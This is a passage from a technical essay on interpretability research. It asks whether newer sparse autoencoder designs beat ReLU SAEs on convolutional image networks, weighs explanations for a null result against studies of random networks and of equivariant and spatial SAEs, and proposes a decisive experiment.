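Neighbouring positions in a convolutional grid depend on much of the same part of the image. With a 3 by 3 filter, two adjacent positions share six of their nine inputs. After two such layers, each position depends on a 5 by 5 area and shares 20 of its 25 inputs with its neighbour. Activation vectors at neighbouring positions should therefore be similar, though there seem to be no published correlations for the layers used in SAE studies.

 

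The 49 positions in one photograph violate the i.i.d. assumption that training examples are independent draws from the same source. If the average correlation between them were 0.5, they would be only as informative as about two independent examples for estimating an average, since 49 / (1 + 48 × 0.5) = 1.96. The 60 million vectors that ConvNeXt produces from ImageNet may therefore vary much less than 60 million tokens from different texts. Patches in a vision transformer and words in a document are also related to their neighbours, so this is a difference of degree.

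Correlated examples matter most for designs that estimate something from each batch. A JumpReLU SAE adjusts each threshold using only the few inputs that fall close to it. If those inputs all come from one image, the estimate is noisier than it would be with the same number of independent inputs. A BatchTopK SAE shares its latents across the batch, so a batch taken entirely from one crowded street scene would have too few for every position. Shuffling positions from many images, as Gorton did, should largely solve both problems. TopK selects latents separately for each vector, so the mix of images in a batch doesn't affect which ones it keeps.

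Pooled vectors should have far fewer zeros than the positions they come from, because a channel's average over the grid is zero only if the channel is zero at every position. If each channel were zero at 60% of positions independently, the chance of it being zero at all 49 positions would be about one in 70 billion. Real positions are correlated, so the true chance is higher.

Pooling also weakens the features of small objects. A feature with strength 4.9 at one position and 0 at the other 48 has a strength of 0.1 in the pooled vector. A ReLU SAE with λ = 0.2 would drop it, because λ/2 is 0.1. JumpReLU would drop it if its threshold were above 0.1, and TopK would drop it if k other latents had larger values. All three designs could miss the same small objects, which could make them look alike in a test on pooled vectors.

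Pooled vectors should also vary less in how many features they contain, because almost every photograph has something in it somewhere. This would remove much of the disadvantage of using a fixed k, as may have happened in Olson and colleagues' ResNet comparison.

### A fixed budget on plain and busy positions

A simple example shows how much a fixed k could matter. Suppose an SAE reconstructs equal numbers of plain positions, such as clear sky, with 2 true features each, and busy positions, such as a crowded street, with 40 each. Every feature has strength 1, the feature directions are perpendicular, and there is noise of strength 0.05 in other directions. All the SAEs below have an average L0 of 21, to match the average number of true features. The errors reported for them exclude the noise.

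| Design | Latents, plain | Latents, busy | Squared error for one of each | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 21 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 45% |
| BatchTopK, average of 21 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| ReLU, λ = 0.2 | 2 | 40 | 0.42 | 1% |

At the plain position, TopK uses 19 latents too many. The extra latents copy noise, so a latent for wheels might fire faintly on clear sky. At the busy position, TopK has 19 latents too few, so its reconstruction omits 19 features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU use one latent for each true feature and none for noise. The original design, the ReLU SAE, also finds the right latents, but shrinkage reduces each value from 1 to 0.9. TopK therefore does worse than the ReLU SAE, even though TopK has no shrinkage.

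Real features vary in strength, which makes TopK's problem smaller. If the 19 weakest features at the busy position each had a strength of 0.3, TopK would leave 7% of the total unexplained and the ReLU SAE 2%. At a strength of 0.12, TopK would leave less unexplained than the ReLU SAE, 1.2% compared with 1.8%. So whether TopK beats the ReLU SAE on a convolutional network could depend on how much the dropped features contribute.

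The number of latents needed per token also varies widely in language models, as Bussmann and colleagues found with BatchTopK, yet TopK still outperforms ReLU there. This suggests that the features TopK drops in these models are mostly weak. No one seems to have published a count of active latents at each position of a convolutional network, so it isn't clear whether the same is true of images.

JumpReLU's fixed threshold can discard real but faint features. At a position where activations are small, a threshold of 0.5 removes a feature of strength 0.3. TopK keeps it because it compares latents only with others at the same position. The difference would barely change FVU, since the feature contributes only 0.09 to the vector's squared length, but a researcher looking for subtle textures might still prefer TopK.

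The example also shows why equal L0 can be ambiguous. If 80% of the positions in whole images are plain, the JumpReLU SAE's average L0 is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6, while TopK's is still 21. Matching their L0 on whole images would require setting TopK's k to about 10, and TopK would then miss about 30 of the 40 features at every busy position.

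## What a failure to carry over would show

Suppose a well-run experiment finds that gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are no better than ReLU SAEs on a convolutional network. It would be tempting to conclude that SAEs are a flawed way to interpret such networks. The argument has five steps:

1. The redesigned SAEs do not reconstruct activations better than the ReLU SAE on convolutional networks.
2. The comparison would have revealed an improvement if there had been one.
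3. The redesigns improve reconstruction on any network that represents features as sparse sums of directions.
4. Convolutional networks therefore do not represent features that way.
5. SAEs look for sparse sums of directions, so they are the wrong tool for convolutional networks.

Researchers have not yet shown that the redesigns fail on convolutional networks (step 1). The main evidence that they do is Olson and colleagues' ResNet result, but the same set-up also showed little difference between designs on DINOv2, where Fel and colleagues found a clear difference.

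The claim that the redesigns help wherever features are sparse directions (step 3) is too strong, even if the penalty view is right. If the directions hardly overlap, a ReLU SAE needs only a weak penalty, so it has little shrinkage and few false alarms for a redesign to correct. A null result would then mean that the original SAE was already adequate.

The conclusion that SAEs are the wrong tool (step 5) lumps together assumptions that could fail separately. An SAE on a convolutional network assumes that features are directions, that few are active at each position, that one dictionary suits every position, and that the encoder can ignore neighbouring positions. If only the last two are wrong, researchers can still use SAEs but need a different kind.

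That leaves the sensitivity of the comparison (step 2) and the structure of the activations (step 4). Between them they allow at least five explanations of a null result:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tuning | The gap between designs changes with the learning rate, penalty or threshold window, or one design has many more dead latents | Nothing about convolutional networks |
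| A task too easy to separate designs | All designs do almost perfectly, and a gap appears at a lower L0 or in another layer | The ReLU SAE is good enough for that task |
| A measure that can't detect the gain | Designs score the same, but so do SAEs with random parts | The gain may exist |
| A wrong assumption about spatial structure | All standard designs do equally badly, but an SAE that uses neighbours or symmetry does better | Image networks need differently structured SAEs |
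| Features that are not sparse directions | No design does better on real activations than on random vectors with the same mean and covariance | SAEs are unsuitable for that layer |

### Tuning, easy tasks and insensitive measures

Poor tuning is the easiest explanation for a failure to check. Researchers can plot each design's best error against the number of settings tried. If one design's best error is still falling when the trials end, the comparison is premature. This check also helps prevent a false success, since a badly tuned ReLU SAE can make a redesign look better than it is.

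An easy task is harder to notice, because the scores look good. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, for example, a convolutional network sorts images of neurons into four classes, one healthy and three with mutations linked to Parkinson's disease. With 4,096 latents in a gated SAE, raising λ from 200 to 3,200 cut L0 from 13.2 to 2.9 and tripled FVU from 0.24 to 0.72. Yet a linear classifier's accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.2%.

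At that rate, a redesign that lowered FVU from 0.40 to 0.27 would raise accuracy by about 0.35 points. The paper lists one of its settings twice, with accuracies that differ by 0.36 points, so noise could hide a gain of this size. The task would then show no difference between designs even if one reconstructed activations much better.

Comparing SAEs only on reconstruction error can also hide a difference between them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features,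 while the others recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

This doesn't mean TopK would find more features in a convolutional network. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, and the test had no ReLU SAE. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's success is specific to their simplified data, because TopK had no such advantage on a real language model.

They used that model, Gemma-2-2B, to test whether standard measures can distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160. Probing means predicting a concept from a single latent, and editing means changing one fact without disturbing others, as tested by RAVEL.

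| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder held near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Language models also described the latents of the SAE held near random directions almost as accurately as those of the fully trained SAE (0.88 compared with 0.90).

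Korznikov and colleagues say that the partly random SAEs "match" trained ones, but in their own tests on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

Training also had considerable freedom to move the dictionary towards real features in the SAE held near random directions. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point.

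Probing and editing measures are only weakly sensitive to whether an SAE's parts are learned or random. Two trained designs probably differ by less than that, so we would learn little if ReLU and TopK SAEs tied on such a measure on a convolutional network.

In vision, Korznikov and colleagues only inspected by eye the images that activated rare latents in trained and random SAEs on CLIP. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

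### When a redesign fails but SAEs do not

Comparing SAE designs with each other can't show whether any of them is good. To learn that, researchers have to compare SAEs with something else, such as the network's own channels or an older method like ICA.

Olson and colleagues found almost no difference between SAE designs on a ResNet, but they still conclude that SAE latents in vision models are semantically meaningful. They also report that the latents help to detect images unlike the training data and reflect how a model organises its categories. These conclusions cover their vision models in general, so they are weaker evidence about the ResNet.

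Another possibility is that SAEs work on convolutional networks (CNNs) but add little. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a method for explaining a classifier's decisions in words. The paper found a TopK SAE "not essential for CNNs but crucial for Transformers". It attributes the difference to transformers recognising objects more compositionally, which leaves their features more entangled.

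If that is right, the channels of a convolutional network already mostly represent one feature each, and a better SAE has little left to separate. This can't be true of every channel, since some InceptionV1 neurons respond to unrelated things, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. But it would explain a null result without any fault in the redesigns or in SAEs themselves.

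If SAEs themselves failed, no latent or small group of latents would track a property, even though a linear classifier trained with labels could find it in the activations and changing its direction would change the network's output. If this happened for many properties, with every SAE design and at every reasonable L0, it would be strong evidence against using SAEs on that layer. A tie between ReLU and TopK SAEs is much weaker evidence.

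### SAEs built for spatial and symmetric data

If an SAE makes a wrong assumption about images, replacing ReLU with TopK won't correct it. Three recent projects change the assumption instead.

*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) starts from the fact that rotating an image usually changes a network's activations. Suppose a network represents an upright shape by the direction (1, 0), and each quarter turn of the image rotates that direction by 90 degrees. The same shape then produces (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in its other orientations, so an ordinary SAE needs four latents to represent it.

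An equivariant SAE needs one latent and a matrix M that describes the effect of a quarter turn. Training has two independent parts:

- The SAE learns to produce the same latents, or the same reconstruction, for every orientation of an image. In one version, it receives the activation of a rotated image and has to reconstruct the activation of the upright one.
- The matrix M learns to convert upright activations into rotated ones. Applying M twice gives a half turn, and applying it three times gives three quarters of a turn.

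Erdogan and Lucic first tested this on artificial activations with 16 dimensions and between 8 and 32 known features. As the number of features grew, the equivariant SAEs recovered the known directions better than ordinary TopK SAEs did, even though their reconstructions were worse. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary SAEs learned directions that match no real feature but help reconstruct many inputs.

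The choice of k may have contributed. On average only one feature was active, but every SAE could use three latents. Spare latents let an ordinary SAE combine directions that match no feature, so testing k = 1 would be useful.

They also tested their method on two convolutional networks, a small autoencoder trained on pictures of simple shapes and a ConvNeXt trained on galaxy images. On the autoencoder, M explained 99.3% of the variance in rotated activations, compared with 17.6% for the assumption that rotation changes nothing. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 94.2% and 90.8%, so its activations changed little with rotation.

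For the shapes, they trained classifiers on SAE reconstructions and averaged the results over the convolutional network, a network without convolutions and a vision transformer. With k = 4 and reconstructions built from four latents, the F1 score for detecting a shape in any orientation was 0.745 with an equivariant SAE and 0.667 with an ordinary one. For detecting a shape in a specific orientation, the scores were 0.760 and 0.563.

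The larger gain may be partly artificial. To rebuild a rotated activation, the equivariant method needs the number of times to apply M. If the test supplied this number, the classifier received information about orientation that the ordinary SAE had to extract from the activations. The smaller gain is more convincing because orientation doesn't matter for that task.

On the small convolutional network, equivariant SAEs tended to have both lower reconstruction error and better classification than ordinary SAEs. On ConvNeXt, they classified galaxies more accurately but reconstructed activations worse, so anyone judging by reconstruction alone would have rejected the more useful SAE.

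Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, change only the encoder. A standard encoder computes the latents at a grid position from that position's vector, while theirs uses a convolution that also takes the surrounding positions as input. It then keeps the k largest latents at each position, and a single dictionary shared by all positions reconstructs the activations. If the convolution covers only one position, the design becomes an ordinary TopK SAE.

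Neighbouring positions could help the encoder resolve interference. Suppose the vector at one position is equally consistent with an animal's ear and a leaf. Fur at the surrounding positions would be evidence for the ear. But a latent might then fire because of what surrounds a position rather than what is there, which would make it harder to interpret. A 3 by 3 encoder also has nine times as many weights as a 1 by 1 encoder, so a fair comparison would have to account for its size.

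Zhou and colleagues used this encoder on DINOv3 to test a way of generating images that illustrate a latent. DINOv3 is a vision transformer, so the convolution was in the SAE, not in the network under study.

The third project changes what a latent is. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, give each concept a map over the image instead of a single number. The reconstruction is

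x̂ = D₁ ∗ z₁ + D₂ ∗ z₂ + … + Dₙ ∗ zₙ

where zᵢ is the map for concept i, Dᵢ is a small pattern, and ∗ is convolution, which places a copy of the pattern wherever the map is active. One sparsity rule limits how many concepts an image can use, and another limits where each can be active. The method learns the patterns as combinations of waves of different frequencies. Limiting where a map can be active is an older idea, which *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) applied to a convolutional autoencoder trained on images.

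When a handwritten digit moved across an image, this method kept using the same concepts and moved the activity within their maps, while an ordinary SAE switched to different latents. On synthetic data built from known patterns, the method recovered them. It also recovered smooth patterns better than a convolutional SAE when both started far from the correct solution.

Tolooshams and colleagues trained on images, not network activations. Their ordinary SAE took the whole image as one vector, so it had to learn a separate latent for each place the digit could be. An SAE that uses one dictionary for all positions of a convolutional layer avoids this problem because the same latent can fire at any position. On such a layer, the new method's advantage would have to come from patterns that extend over several positions.

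Tolooshams and colleagues reached a given R² with about a tenth as many concepts, but each of their concepts comes with a whole map of values. They say that the two kinds of sparsity are not directly equivalent.

Of these three projects, only the equivariant SAE provides evidence from convolutional networks. It suggests that the right assumption about images can improve latents without improving reconstruction. But all of Erdogan and Lucic's SAEs used TopK, so we can't tell whether symmetry explains any tie between TopK and ReLU.

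### Interpretable latents from untrained networks

If the improvements don't carry over, the most serious explanation is that the network's features aren't sparse directions. SAEs on convolutional networks find latents that people can interpret, which is evidence against this explanation, but work on untrained language models weakens that evidence.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights were random. As a control, they gave the trained models random noise in place of each word's usual input vector, with new noise each time the word appeared.

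Heap and colleagues scored each latent by how well a language model's explanation predicted which words activated it, much as in the JumpReLU study. In the largest model, SAEs on trained and random networks scored similarly, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random networks.

A random network can produce such latents if its input already has sparse structure. Suppose an input vector is x = Fs, where the columns of F are feature directions and s is a sparse list of strengths. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives (WF)s. This changes the directions but not s, so an SAE can still find s.

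Random networks may also add sparsity of their own. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random ReLU network. Before the data passed through the network, an SAE could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the unstructured data. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller. They leave open which of these effects explains the Pythia results.

Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that automatic interpretability scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed in larger ones. Another study found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that rare things in text tend to be meaningful concepts, while useful chess concepts need not be rare.

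Their own data support a better reply, which is that SAEs did find something different in the trained models, but the average interpretability score didn't show it. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if latents became more abstract. In random models it stayed low, which means many latents detected only one or a few tokens.

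Heap and colleagues accept this. They say only that high average scores don't prove an SAE has found learned features, and they add that an SAE on a random network may be correctly describing the network's simple behaviour.

The problem could be at least as serious for images. Natural images have sparse structure of their own, and sparse coding of raw pixels produces edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. An SAE on an untrained convolutional network might therefore find clear edges and textures. There seems to be no published test of this, so nobody knows how many of the interpretable latents in trained convolutional networks depend on training.

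### What a success would show

If the redesigns did reduce error on convolutional networks, that would count against the idea that their gains depend on language or on the transformer architecture. It would also give practitioners a good reason to use them when they need accurate reconstructions, for example to substitute for a layer's activations when running the rest of the network.

If TopK outperformed ReLU on ConvNeXt, researchers would still have to find out whether its dictionary directions were closer to the network's own features. On Gemma, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with dictionaries held near random directions explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE. A better rule for selecting latents can therefore make up for much worse directions.

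If TopK beat ReLU on a trained convolutional network, that result by itself would not show that the gain depends on what the network learned. If TopK beat ReLU by as much on an untrained copy of the network, the most likely cause would be sparse structure in the images or in the output of random layers. The gain would still be real, but it would be little evidence about learned features.

### A decisive experiment

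Separating these explanations requires a test case where the gain is known to exist, such as the language model Gemma-2-2B, on which SAEBench found a clear gap between ReLU and the newer designs. If the same training code doesn't reproduce that gap, a null result on images isn't evidence that the gain fails to carry over.

The image networks should be a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-Tiny and a small vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet labels with the same procedure. They have similar numbers of parameters. With standard image sizes and 16-pixel patches for the transformer, each also has layers with a 14 by 14 grid, so SAEs can use the same number of positions per image from all three.

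Each network needs SAEs on an early, a middle and a late layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that most SAE studies of vision transformers focus on later layers and rely heavily on inspecting example images. A late layer may also be the easiest to reconstruct in a network trained on labels.

The experiment should train ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs at L0s of about 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, with three random starts each. That makes 4 networks × 3 layers × 4 designs × 5 sparsity levels × 3 starts = 720 SAEs. Every design should get the same number of tuning trials, and 12 per design on each layer would add 576 shorter runs. All designs should use the same training vectors and comparable remedies for dead latents. Adding BatchTopK would show whether any weakness of TopK comes from its fixed k.

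Three runs of each design are enough to detect a large gain but not a small one. If repeated runs of a design differ by about 2% in FVU, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6%. The experiment could then rule out a 25% reduction in error, but not a 3% one. The researchers should decide beforehand how small a gain they would count as a failure to carry over.

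FVU should come with a separate figure for the error outside the first principal component, so that one dominant direction can't hide a difference. Other measures should include:

- the change in the network's predictions when reconstructions replace its activations;
- the match between latents and concepts that people have labelled in the images, as in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*;
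- the response of latents when researchers edit one attribute of an image;
- the performance of the network's own channels, PCA and ICA on the same tests;
- the results of the same SAEs on untrained copies of the networks, and of SAEs with random dictionaries.

A separate test should use InceptionV1, because its curve detectors are among the few well-documented features in a convolutional network. Researchers would train all four designs on the same layer and show the network artificial curves at 10-degree steps. They could count how many of the 36 orientations have a latent that responds strongly to that angle and weakly to distant ones. Repeating the test on an untrained InceptionV1 would show how many such latents appear without the network learning anything.

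*IRIS* (2026) is a partial precedent. It trained ReLU SAEs with 2,048 latents on several vision models and measured the fraction of latents that responded selectively to the orientation of striped patterns. It used the same λ for every model, which does not make the SAEs equally sparse, so the InceptionV1 test should match L0 instead.

The main comparison could come out in several ways:

| Where the redesigns beat ReLU | Most likely explanation |
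|---|---|
| All four networks | The gain carries over to convolutional networks |
| The language model and the vision transformer | Something about convolutional networks removes the gain |
| All except ResNet-50 | A property of ResNet-50, such as its non-negative activations, removes the gain |
| Only the language model | Images or training on class labels removes the gain |
| None | The set-up can't detect the gain |

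If the gain appeared only on the language model, the next step would be to repeat the test on image networks trained without labels. If it was missing only on the two convolutional networks, researchers could try equivariant SAEs and convolutional encoders on them, testing each with ReLU and with TopK.
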